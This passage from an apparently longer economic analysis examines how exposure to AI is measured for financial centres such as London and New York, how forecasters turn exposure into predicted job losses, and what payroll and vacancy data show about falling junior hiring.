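New York has about the same score as Huntsville, Alabama, a centre of aerospace research. Software development is one of the most exposed sectors in the index, so cities with many advertisements for engineers score highest.

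Using advertisements also creates a problem for tracking financial centres. If New York's banks responded to AI by freezing recruitment, they would post fewer advertisements, and a larger share of the city's advertisements would be for nurses and waiters. The city's exposure score would fall just as AI began to affect its jobs. The index also applies one national score to each sector, so a bank's trading floor in Manhattan gets the same score as a local branch in Ohio.

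### Other financial centres

The OECD names Zurich, London and Prague as examples of metropolitan regions with high expected exposure. For EU countries, it groups each country's cities together. The cities of Luxembourg, a centre for investment funds, reach 84% on the measure that puts London at 77%. Outside Luxembourg and Spain, the national figures range from 53% in Romania to 64% in Sweden. Germany's cities as a group fall within that range, but Frankfurt could be well above the German average because it has so many banks.

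HKU Business School's *Initial Efforts to Empirically Measure AI Activity and its Impacts* concludes that Hong Kong's mix of occupations leaves it highly exposed. The researchers looked at adoption separately, using evidence such as patents and job postings that list generative AI skills.

Two estimates of Singapore's exposure differ widely. Human Resources Online, a trade publication, reports an ILO estimate that 42.2% of employment there is exposed, the highest share in Southeast Asia. *Parity or Polarisation*, a study of the country's AI divide, cites a 2024 estimate by Khan that 77% of workers are in highly exposed occupations. The IMF's *Impact of AI on Singapore's Labor Market* (2024) also describes the country as highly exposed and attributes this to its large skilled workforce.

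The ILO's estimate of 42.2% seems to put Singapore just below London's 46%, but the two figures may not be comparable. The ILO's full scale has a "minimal exposure" category below Level 1, the level Dwan-O'Reilly counts as limited exposure. The ILO's report on Southeast Asia also discusses jobs with "at least minimal" exposure. If the 42.2% includes jobs in the minimal category, Singapore's figure would be lower under the London definition.

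## From exposure to predicted job losses

To predict job losses from a city's exposure, a forecaster also has to estimate how much time AI saves on exposed tasks, how many firms use it, how much more customers buy if prices fall, and what employers do with the time saved. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* calls for more work on how well exposure measures predict what happens to jobs.

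### From saved time to jobs

Suppose 60% of an industry's working time is exposed, AI saves half of that time, and half of firms adopt it. The labour needed for each unit of output, such as a settled trade or an audited set of accounts, falls by

g = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

If the industry sold no more than before, it would need 15% fewer workers. But lower prices usually bring in more business. The price elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon), measures how strongly: it is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. If labour is the only cost and firms pass the whole saving on to customers, the price falls to 1 − g of its old level and sales grow to (1 − g)^(−ε). Multiplying sales by the labour needed per unit gives

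employment = (1 − g)^(1 − ε)

The last column below shows what happens if firms pass on only half the saving and keep the rest as profit.

| ε | Sales, full saving passed on | Employment, full saving passed on | Employment, half passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | −15% | −15% |
| 0.5 | +8% | −8% | −12% |
| 1 | +18% | No change | −8% |
| 1.5 | +28% | +8% | −4% |

If firms pass all of their cost savings on to customers through lower prices, employment grows when the price elasticity of demand (ε) is above 1. If they pass on half, the price falls by only 7.5%, and the industry adds jobs only if ε exceeds about 2.1.

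The last column also applies if firms pass on the whole saving but labour makes up only half of their costs. Banks also pay for offices, market data, software and the AI itself. If labour is half of costs and firms keep half the saving, the price falls by less than 4%, and employment drops by 10% even at an elasticity of 1.5.

The elasticity probably differs a lot between services within the same bank. Few clients would trade more if reconciling their trades became cheaper, so ε for a reconciliation clerk's work is likely close to zero. Demand for financial advice may be more elastic, because many people who can't afford it today might buy it at half the price.

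### One city in a world market

A city that sells its services worldwide can win business from other cities, so demand for its services may be much more elastic than demand for the industry as a whole. How much this helps depends on which cities adopt AI first.

In the invented example below, ε for the worldwide industry is 0.5, but clients switch easily between financial centres, so a city that becomes 1% cheaper than its rivals sells about 3% more. Adoption lowers labour per unit by 15%, firms pass on the whole saving to clients through lower prices, and London is too small to affect the world price.

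| Who adopts AI | London's employment |
|---|---|
| Firms everywhere | −8% |
| Only firms in London | +38% |
| Only firms in rival cities | −33% |

If London's rivals adopt AI and London does not, it loses a third of the jobs because its clients leave. That gives London's banks a strong reason to adopt AI even if the industry as a whole then employs fewer people. Large banks operate in several financial centres and buy AI from the same few suppliers, so the first row is probably the closest to reality. In that case, London would face roughly the industry's elasticity.

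### What employers do with the time

The formula assumes that employers turn every hour saved into lower staff costs. They could instead have analysts cover more companies, let compliance staff check more payments, or send people home earlier.

The Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* predicts that some firms will realise the savings from AI by cutting staff. Using past rates of labour shedding, it estimates that AI could eventually displace 1 to 3 million UK jobs. In its scenarios, displacement peaks at between 60,000 and 275,000 jobs a year, compared with average job losses of 450,000 a year over the previous decade.

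In the most likely scenario, PoliticsHome reports, nearly 1.5 million workers lose their jobs, and new tasks make up for the losses after about five years. In the worst scenario, three million lose their jobs and the lag is ten years. Redundancies peak around 2040 in the most likely scenario, which now looks late because the model dates from 2024, before AI agents could do much office work. Faster adoption would concentrate the same losses in fewer years, making the comparison with ordinary job turnover less reassuring.

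### The Tufts model

Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University's Fletcher School, published one of the few studies to predict job losses city by city, *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026). The group projects that AI will put 9.3 million of 151 million US jobs at risk within two to five years, along with $757 billion of annual income. Finance and insurance would lose 16.5% of its jobs, compared with 4.3% in manufacturing.

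The report includes an exposure index that combines three older sets of scores, but the index plays no part in the job-loss figures. According to the method note from Digital Planet, the losses come from records of how people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, in six steps:

1. For each general work activity, the researchers combine Claude conversations that hand over the work with Copilot conversations in which the user and the AI had the same goal. They divide the result by how often American workers do the activity.
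2. This gives only relative amounts of use. The researchers assume that the most automated activity is already 25% automated and scale the others to match.
3. They assume that every activity follows the same S-shaped (logistic) curve, and move each one five units along it.
4. They convert automated tasks into lost jobs with a regression by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who related changes in occupations' tasks to changes in employment over recent decades. An occupation shrinks if it loses tasks. It also shrinks if the remaining tasks require more expertise, because fewer people are qualified to do them.
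5. They reduce the losses for physical jobs by a third, two thirds or the full amount.
6. They multiply each occupation's loss by its local headcount, and then by its median pay.

In the third step, moving five units along the curve multiplies the odds of automation (the automated share divided by the non-automated share) by about 148. The table applies the same formula to smaller and larger moves.

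| Share automated now | After 3 units | After 5 units (Digital Planet's choice) | After 7 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 13% | 52% |
| 1% | 17% | 60% | 92% |
| 10% | 69% | 94% | 99% |
| 25% | 87% | 98% | Over 99% |

The method note gives no conversion between these units and years, so the two-to-five-year horizon doesn't come from the curve. Digital Planet's estimate ranges from 2.7 million jobs and $200 billion of income with a slower curve to 19.5 million jobs and $1.5 trillion of income with a faster one.

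The 25% in the second step is also an assumption, and it ties every activity's starting share to the activity people automate most. If use of AI for that activity doubled and nothing else changed, every other activity's starting share would halve. An activity that had started at 1% would start at 0.5% and reach 43% instead of 60%, so the model would predict fewer job losses even though people were using AI more.

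The fourth step includes the demand response implicitly. The Fletcher School summarises the results as a loss of 0.75 percentage points of jobs for each point of automation. For a small saving, the formula above gives about the same loss with an elasticity of 0.25 and full pass-through. The model therefore allows for only a little extra demand, and its estimate is based on earlier technologies.

The regression also compares occupations with one another. If the number of typists fell while the number of analysts grew, it would link the loss of tasks to an occupation's relative decline, even if total employment rose. Adding up the predicted declines treats them all as net losses. Digital Planet leaves out new jobs because it considers the evidence on them too thin. The $757 billion is therefore the annual pay of the jobs the model predicts will be lost. Household income would fall by that much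 only if none of the displaced workers found other work and nobody else's pay rose.

Digital Planet also argues that augmentation leads to displacement, on the grounds that the jobs with the most AI-assisted tasks have the largest predicted losses. But both measures draw on Claude's usage records, and the losses are predicted by a model rather than observed. The correlation therefore can't show that workers who get more help from AI are more likely to lose their jobs.

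### New York's place in the ranking

New York would lose the most jobs of any metropolitan area, more than 600,000, mostly because of its size. The model covers about 9 million jobs there, so the loss is roughly 7%, only slightly above the national 6%. San Jose has the highest predicted rate of any major area, at 9.9%. Seven large metropolitan areas, including New York, would each lose at least $20 billion of income a year.

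Predicted job losses are proportionally far higher in finance than in New York as a whole because most New Yorkers work in other industries. Programmers' heavy use of Claude probably also raises the predicted losses in San Jose and Seattle relative to those in New York.

The report's figures don't establish that job losses in finance would fall mainly on lower-paid staff. Digital Planet infers this from its estimate that the industry would lose 16.5% of its jobs but 14.6% of its income. However, it calculates lost income from each occupation's median pay and total income from mean pay, where the mean is available. If every occupation in an industry lost 10% of its jobs, and median pay were $90,000 and mean pay $100,000, the calculated income loss would be 9%. A few very high salaries pull the mean above the median in much of finance, so this mismatch alone could explain the gap.

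### The OBR's scenarios

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts for the UK's public finances, included a "technological displacement" scenario in its March 2026 forecast. In this scenario, new technology replaces workers and the long-run unemployment rate settles at 5.5% instead of 4.1%. That is a little under half a million more unemployed people in a labour force of about 34 million.

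The OBR chose the 5.5% rate as an input, and used the same rate in another scenario where higher labour costs reduce employment without any role for AI. In the AI scenario, it also assumed that the remaining workers produce just enough extra to keep GDP unchanged, and that their pay doesn't rise to match. For the economy as a whole, this corresponds to the ε = 0 row of the table, where firms need about 1.5% less labour per unit of output and employment falls by the full amount. The OBR designed the scenario to test how displacement would affect tax revenue, and it can't show how likely displacement is.

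The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), published in July, includes a much more extreme scenario, in which wages and salaries fall from 40% of GDP in 2030–31 to 20% in 2075–76 because AI reduces the number of jobs, weakens workers' bargaining power, or both. GDP is again the same as in the baseline. The average effective tax rate is 46% on wages and 27% on profits, so moving 20% of GDP from wages to profits costs the Treasury 19% of that amount, or almost 4% of GDP. The OBR calls the scenario highly stylised and places its fall in wages at the upper end of those in the literature.

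The same report repeats an estimate that attracted more attention, from the OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (2025), that over ten years AI could expose around 10% of the UK labour force to substitution and complement the work of a further 30%. The Oman Observer's *Three in four London jobs are ‘under threat’ from AI* turned this into a forecast that 3.4 million people could lose their jobs.

The 10% is better understood as an estimate of exposure than as a prediction of job losses, because losses on that scale would imply faster productivity growth than the OBR projects from AI. If AI replaced a tenth of the workforce and output stayed the same, the remaining workers would each produce 11% more. Spread over a decade, that would add about 1.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The OBR's central estimate of AI's contribution is 0.2 points, and its most optimistic scenario is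 0.8. Productivity would still rise if the displaced workers found other jobs, because total output would be higher.

The central estimate may be too cautious. The OBR expected most of the gain to come in the second half of the decade, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October after another year of rapid progress in AI, left the forecast for medium-term growth in total factor productivity (how efficiently the economy uses labour and capital) unchanged from March. All these scenarios cover the whole UK, and a similar national loss would probably affect London more if it fell mainly on office work.

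### Forecasts of bank job cuts

*From mild to wild* (Norman, 2026) collects forecasts for banking under a heading that puts up to 20% of the sector's jobs at risk. Morgan Stanley had recently doubled its forecast of job losses from AI. By contrast, a senior banker told City journalists to expect no material effect, hours after Standard Chartered announced plans to cut thousands of jobs.

HSBC's executives believe AI could eventually affect 20,000 roles, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Oman Observer. That is about a tenth of the bank's workforce, but AI can affect a role without eliminating it.

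Forecasters have reasons to overstate or understate job losses. Investment bank analysts write for shareholders, who gain if banks spend less on staff. Executives may want to impress the same shareholders, or to avoid alarming employees they still need. Digital Planet notes that shares in the payments company Block rose by around 20% after it announced AI-related layoffs of about 40% of its staff. Such gains encourage companies to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

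Oxford Economics' *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (2026) considers mass unemployment improbable because AI would have to raise productivity enormously and mainly replace workers. It concedes that AI may be better at automating jobs than earlier technologies were. A financial centre could lose many jobs without such an extreme change in the national economy.

### Which inputs move the result most

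The table below starts from the first example, in which the elasticity is 0.5, the full saving is passed on, and employment falls by 8%. Each row changes only one input. The ranges are illustrative.

| Input | What it rests on | Range | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed | Ratings and usage records | 40% to 80% | −5% to −11% |
| Time saved on exposed work | Some measurement, but mostly assumption | 25% to 75% | −4% to −12% |
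| Adoption | Surveys, which rarely measure how much work AI does | 20% to 90% | −3% to −15% |
| Share of saved time that employers turn into lower staff costs | Assumption, sometimes guided by past behaviour | 0% to 100% | None to −8% |
| Share of the saving passed on in prices | Assumption | 0% to 100% | −15% to −8% |
| Elasticity of demand | Assumption | 0 to 1.5 | −15% to +8% |

Adoption looks like the best measured of these, but the share of firms using AI doesn't show how much of their work they use it for. In a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in several countries, reported in a paper co-written by the Resolution Foundation's research director, around 70% of firms used AI. A bank counts as a user whether it has automated its reconciliations or given one team a chatbot. If 70% of firms used AI for a fifth of their exposed work, adoption in the formula would be 14%, and employment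 would fall by only about 2%.

Estimates of AI's overall effect on productivity combine exposure, time savings and adoption, and they vary widely. The OBR's scenarios run from under 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year. The consultancy BCG estimates 0.3 to 0.8 points for the UK from current AI capabilities alone. The UK government cites OECD estimates of 0.4 to 1.2 points.

Of the inputs in the table, the elasticity has the widest range of effects and is the only one that can turn the loss into a gain. It also matters more as AI improves. If labour per unit of output fell by half instead of 15%, employment would fall by 50% at an elasticity of 0 and by 29% at 0.5, but rise by 41% at 1.5. A good estimate of how many more legal documents, audits or investment reports clients would buy at lower prices would therefore narrow a financial centre's forecast more than another set of exposure scores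 would.

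## What hiring and employment data show

If AI were already replacing office workers, the effect should appear in data on employment and job vacancies. Researchers can't observe how many jobs there would have been without AI, so they usually compare occupations with high and low exposure scores before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The most discussed result comes from US payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. They put the gap at 19%, because the more exposed occupations ended with 89 young workers for every 100 at the start, 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the less exposed ones.

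This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as slower economic growth. It measures the effect of AI only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it isn't a count of lost jobs. If a graduate who would have become an analyst became a care worker instead, one group would lose a worker and the other would gain one, so that person would count twice in the gap.

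Where the data allow, researchers compare more and less exposed workers at the same firm in the same month. If a bank's profits fall and it cuts all its hiring by a tenth, hiring falls by the same proportion in both groups and the comparison doesn't change. The comparison can't separate AI from other reasons to cut analysts more than security guards, and it misses any effect AI has on the size of the whole firm.

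### What each source records

| Source | What it shows well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records | Who works where, at what age and in what occupation, with little delay | Whether the employer uses AI, and firms that use another payroll provider |
| Job advertisements | Changes in employers' plans | Whether anyone got the job |
| Surveys | A representative population, and sometimes AI use | Small groups, such as analysts under 25 |
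| Unemployment benefit claims | People who lost a job | Graduates who never had one, and people who moved to a worse one |
| Online career profiles | Which jobs graduates take first | People who have no profile or don't update it |

AI itself has made job advertisements harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton (2025) suggesting that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

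### Young workers on American payrolls

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using the 2023 scores from GPT-4.

The study finds no widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. It cites other researchers, including Gimbel and colleagues (2025) at the Yale Budget Lab, who also see no broad decline in exposed jobs. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Only the youngest workers have clearly fallen behind, and their gap has widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19%.

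The gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large as among those in the least exposed occupations. Widespread dismissals would have made them more likely to leave. Few of these young workers were therefore displaced from jobs they already held. Exposed graduates in California may be an exception, as Hyman and colleagues (2026), cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among them.

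The evidence that points most directly to AI comes from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Employment of young workers fell more in occupations where people tend to hand work over to Claude than in those where they work with it. A one-standard-deviation rise in handing work over is associated with a fall of about 10% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25. The relationship weakens with age and is close to zero for workers over 40. Higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

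Base pay has hardly diverged between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. But the payroll measure leaves out bonuses, so it could miss much of any change in bank pay.

The study's evidence is weaker for graduate jobs, which matter most in a financial centre. Employment among young workers in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. When the researchers account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimate halves to 9 points and is only marginally significant. They argue that this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge taught in formal education. But in occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment among young workers fell with little difference between the more exposed and the less exposed occupations. The difference is clearer in occupations with few graduates,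 which suggests that the evidence applies more to a bank's clerks than to its analysts.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed group lost 13 points relative to the least exposed in the ADP sample, but about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the revision, reports that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and partly reflects revisions to the survey's weights. The ADP figures may therefore be more reliable for finance than for the whole economy, although ADP's sample leans towards larger firms.

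The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the payroll figures every month. Its October 2026 update shows that among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed group, employment fell over the past year by 5.4% for women and 3.1% for men. Both falls are faster than the average since ChatGPT's launch, which is 4.5% a year for women and 2.5% for men. But employment of young women in the least exposed group also fell by 3.6% over the year, compared with average growth of 1.3% a year since the launch. AI exposure is unlikely to explain that fall, so young workers may now also face a broader slowdown.

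### Decline before ChatGPT

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the probability that a worker in each US state and broad occupational group would be claiming benefits in a given month. This risk is normally 20% to 80% lower in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. The difference began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was launched, and in some quarters since 2023 it has disappeared. The risk in exposed occupations levelled off after the launch.

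GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes computer code, became generally available in June 2022. Frank and colleagues doubt that it explains the change, because risk also rose early in office administration, law and engineering.

Frank and colleagues' second test uses more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. The graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had at the same stage, and this too began before ChatGPT. They were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, so the problem seems to have been a weak market for graduates in general. Frank and colleagues add that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found the same timing in US job advertisements. In highly exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior roles fell at similar rates, which doesn't fit the idea that AI affects junior roles first.

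Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the two groups of occupations were already following different trends. In their data, employment of young workers in the most exposed group rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The pandemic gain was gone by November 2022, but the decline continued and has left relative employment about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level. If the decline were only a correction, it should have stopped in late 2022.

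Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that a graduate who never gets hired usually can't claim unemployment insurance. Claims could therefore stay flat while junior hiring collapsed, and the payroll data do show less hiring without more departures. The LinkedIn data could capture graduates who were never hired, but the data only run to December 2024.

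The timing argument also has limits. Frank and colleagues point out that AI models improved continuously, so ChatGPT's launch doesn't cleanly divide a period with AI from one without it. If so, something else must have started a decline that began early, but much better models in 2024 or 2026 could still have contributed to it.

In their February note *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that the decline in exposed junior jobs becomes significant only in 2024 once they control for changes at each firm. They attribute the earlier fall at least partly to causes other than AI. By October 2025 the decline on this measure had reached about 16%, but improvements to the data in the August revision made these estimates more sensitive to how the researchers set up the analysis. Something other than AI probably started the decline. AI may have added to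 it since 2024, but how much is very uncertain.

### Do firms that use AI hire fewer people?

All these comparisons use exposure in place of adoption. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is closer to the real question.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark to official records of jobs, pay and hours. The survey covers 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, financial advisers, legal professionals, office clerks and software developers. The paper compares chatbot users with similar non-users, and workplaces that encourage chatbot use with those that don't, before and after ChatGPT's launch.

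Researchers studying chatbot use in Denmark found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it had in the United States. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't, even when the encouragement came with training and company software.

This may be because 85% of the chatbot users surveyed spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. Where employers supported the tools, about 17% of users had also taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. A job-loss forecast consistent with these results would assume that employers turn little of the saved time into lower staff costs.

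This is the strongest evidence against a large early effect, because it measures use directly. It is less useful for predicting what comes next, because the records end in December 2024, before AI agents could take on much office work, and encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a mild form of adoption. The comparison would also miss an effect that spread to non-users, for instance if firms without chatbots froze junior hiring because they expected to automate the work soon.

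Research on American firms points the other way. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) counted firms as adopters if they advertised jobs dedicated to generative AI. According to Frank and colleagues, junior employment at these firms has fallen since 2023 relative to other firms. Firms that recruit specialists to build AI into their operations have probably adopted it more extensively than firms that let staff use a chatbot, which might explain the different result. Humlum and Vestergaard object that job advertisements may not reliably show which firms use the tools. Frank and colleagues note that in the same study's overall figures, junior employment had begun to lag behind senior employment by mid-2022.

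### British vacancies

The best-known British estimate comes from *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, August 2025). The paper combines GAISI, the exposure index that Henseke and colleagues built from workers' accounts of their own jobs, with official counts of online job advertisements by occupation and area. It estimates that postings were 5.5% lower in the second quarter of 2025 than they would have been if the pre-ChatGPT relationship between exposure and hiring had continued. It also finds that the extra pay associated with exposed work shrank by about 12% between 2017 and 2023–24.

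Henseke and colleagues read this as early evidence that displacement may already outweigh the gains from higher productivity. The data don't go that far. Employers can advertise fewer jobs without cutting any, and the years before ChatGPT are an unusual baseline because they include lockdowns and a hiring boom. The change in pay is measured over six or seven years, and ChatGPT was available for only the last one or two.

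The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another British study, in which firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions. The report describes the evidence across countries as mixed, with little change in total employment but signs that effects are concentrated among junior workers and in particular jobs.

### Vacancies in London's financial district

Postings for corporate lawyers, software developers and management consultants in the City of London had fallen from the hundreds to double digits by June 2026, according to data from the job-search site Adzuna. Bloomberg reported the figures that month in an article that also appeared as The Business Times' *AI turns coders, lawyers and analysts into ghosts of London's past* (2026). A Ukrainian version by Сизов (2026), *Штучний інтелект перетворює кодерів, юристів та аналітиків на безробітних в Лондоні*,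 adds that a search for "financial analyst" in London returned about 80 vacancies, down from more than 350 four years earlier. It also reports that white-collar jobs made up a quarter of all London vacancies, compared with almost half in 2022.

Other counts show a much smaller change:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Adzuna: financial analyst vacancies, London | Down by more than three quarters in four years |
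| LinkedIn: all hiring, London | 32% below January 2019 |
| LinkedIn: all hiring, UK | 24% below January 2019 |
| ONS: finance vacancies, UK, June to August 2026 | 9% below the average since 2001 |

*Financial services hiring in London has never been so average* (Toulon, 2026), the source for the last row, reports 30,000 vacancies against a long-run average of 33,000. The official figure covers every job at financial firms across the country, including branch staff and engineers, while the Adzuna figure covers one job title on one website. Adzuna's comparison also starts in 2022, near the peak of the hiring boom. Both could be right if financial firms are hiring at a fairly normal rate but want far fewer analysts than in 2022. Employers may also have changed the job titles they use or where they advertise.

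Short-term changes in vacancies can't establish whether AI is reducing jobs. The Global Recruiter's *London Finance Jobs Market Hits the Brakes* (2026) reports that the recruitment firm Morgan McKinley counted 1,719 London finance vacancies in July and 1,200 in September. A 30% fall in two months is too sudden to be caused mainly by AI.

In *'AI is not killing all these jobs'* (Koopman, 2026), LinkedIn's UK head, Janine Chamberlin, blames the economy for job losses. She says that the roles most exposed to AI aren't the ones declining fastest, and that London suffers more because so many of its employers are sensitive to interest rates. LinkedIn has data on hiring across many employers, so her view deserves some weight, but the article gives no breakdown by occupation. LinkedIn also belongs to Microsoft, which sells AI software to those employers.

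Legal work fits an AI explanation better. According to The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026), vacancies for paralegals have fallen by more than 60% since 2023, while the number of qualified solicitors has kept growing. A general slump in legal work would probably hurt both. But vacancies can fall much faster than employment, so the drop in vacancies doesn't show a similar drop in the number of paralegals.

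In August 2026, Goldman Sachs analysed more than 800 occupations across several countries, as described in Koopman's *Goldman* (2026). Management consulting and advertising were among the industries whose employment had fallen furthest below its historical trend. Across the whole workforce, annual employment growth was an estimated 0.1 percentage points lower in the US, France and Canada for each additional 10 percentage points of AI exposure. For entry-level workers, it was more than 0.2 points lower in the US and more than 0.6 points lower in Australia.

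These effects are much smaller than the payroll study's. If two American entry-level occupations differ by 50 points in exposure, Goldman's estimate implies that employment in the more exposed one would grow about one percentage point a year more slowly, which adds up to roughly 4% between late 2022 and mid-2026. The exposure measures and definitions of entry level probably differ, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 4% and the payroll study's 19%.

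Total finance employment has held up so far, with payrolls growing in London and securities jobs close to their peak in New York.

### Rival explanations

The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. In Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet call this the most plausible cause of the fall in junior office jobs. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) point out that almost half of the fall in the payroll study had happened by June 2023, only seven months after ChatGPT's launch.

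Frank and colleagues tested statistically whether rising interest rates could explain the apparent effect of AI on unemployment risk. In their data, occupations exposed to AI usually had a lower risk of unemployment, but they lost that advantage as interest rates rose. Once the researchers account for this, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's launch adds almost nothing to the explanation of unemployment risk. If they leave interest rates out, AI appears to have a large effect.

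Brynjolfsson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by measuring how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. Occupations exposed to AI are less sensitive on average, because construction and similar work reacts most strongly. Controlling for this sensitivity changes their main estimate from 17.9 to 17.8 points. But the measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate the harm that higher rates do to banks and software firms. For example, expensive borrowing reduces takeovers, and junior bankers do much of the work on them. Interest rates are a good explanation for 2022 and 2023 but a poorer one for 2025 and 2026, when the gap in the payroll data kept widening although rates had stabilised and then fallen.

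The post-pandemic hiring boom explains much of the later decline in hiring and employment in financial centres. Firms that over-recruited in 2021 and 2022 would have needed fewer new staff afterwards even without AI. The ECB (2026) reports sharp recent falls in euro-area employment in technology, finance and professional services, and finds them consistent with a correction after unusually strong growth. Adzuna's comparison in particular probably overstates the decline because it starts from 2022, a boom year. The boom explains less of the US payroll gap, which is now well beyond its pre-pandemic level.

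Higher payroll taxes are a possible explanation for lower vacancies in Britain. In April 2025, employers' National Insurance rose from 13.8% to 15% of pay, and the annual pay at which it starts fell from £9,100 to £5,000. An employer pays about £870 more a year for a trainee on £30,000, or 2.9% of salary, and about £1,700 more for a manager on £100,000, or 1.7%. The change makes junior staff relatively more expensive, but it raises costs most, relative to pay, for low-paid jobs in shops and restaurants, so it can't easily explain why office vacancies fell as a share of London's total. The fall in analyst vacancies also began about three years before the tax change. Oliver Nash of the Institute for the Future of Work told the London Assembly in November 2026 that National Insurance, energy costs and changes to apprenticeships were likely causes of lower vacancies, alongside AI, but that how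 much AI contributed remains uncertain (Jaffer, 2026, *Young Londoners 'highly exposed' to risk of AI taking jobs*).

In banks, the effects of AI on jobs are hardest to separate from those of offshoring. The jobs most exposed to AI are often the easiest to move, because on-screen work such as reconciling accounts can be done in Bangalore as well as in London. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed junior jobs also did worse among occupations that people can't easily do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. This suggests that outsourcing doesn't fully explain the difference in the United States. The finding doesn't help much with a London back office, where nearly all the work could move. AI may also make offshoring easier, for instance if translation and drafting tools help banks run teams abroad.

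Remote work might also reduce junior hiring, since trainees are harder to teach at a distance. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that accounting for remote work considerably weakens the link between AI exposure and employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried a similar adjustment on the payroll data, their estimate fell only from 18 to 15 points. They suspect the results differ because the studies use different data sources.

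### Why junior hiring can fall first

An employer that needs fewer people can usually avoid redundancies for a while by not replacing those who leave. Suppose a bank has 1,000 analysts, of whom 100 leave each year, and it normally hires 100 graduates to replace them. AI then lets it manage with 60 new graduates. Openings for graduates fall by 40% immediately, but the number of analysts falls by only 4% in the first year. If analysts also become more reluctant to change jobs and only 60 leave, the number doesn't fall at all.

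The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes the US labour market as "low-hire, low-fire" and notes that young adults suffer first because they depend on new vacancies. The same thing would happen in an ordinary slowdown, so a fall in junior hiring isn't by itself a sign of AI. The bank's economists have not settled on one cause. Another of its papers, *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, attributes nearly half of the rise in young people's unemployment in the bank's own district to changes in demand linked to AI.

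AI gives employers another reason to cut junior jobs. Junior staff do much of the drafting, checking and summarising, and they rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which language models reproduce well. Experienced staff know more that isn't written down, such as which client will object to a clause. In the payroll data, junior employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend on formal knowledge, while experienced workers did better in those that depend on practice. The link with formal knowledge is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for education, so it is only suggestive.

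A large fall in junior jobs can be hard to see in national totals. In November 2022, workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the Stanford dashboard's sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. An 11% fall in the number of young workers in those occupations therefore removes less than 0.5% of total employment, which ordinary growth elsewhere can easily offset.

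The decline would spread to older age groups even if firms dismissed no one, because the graduates whom banks didn't hire at 23 in 2023 are missing from their 26-year-old staff in 2026. The Stanford dashboard already shows faint signs of this pattern among workers up to 34, though this could also mean that AI has begun to affect the work of more experienced staff.

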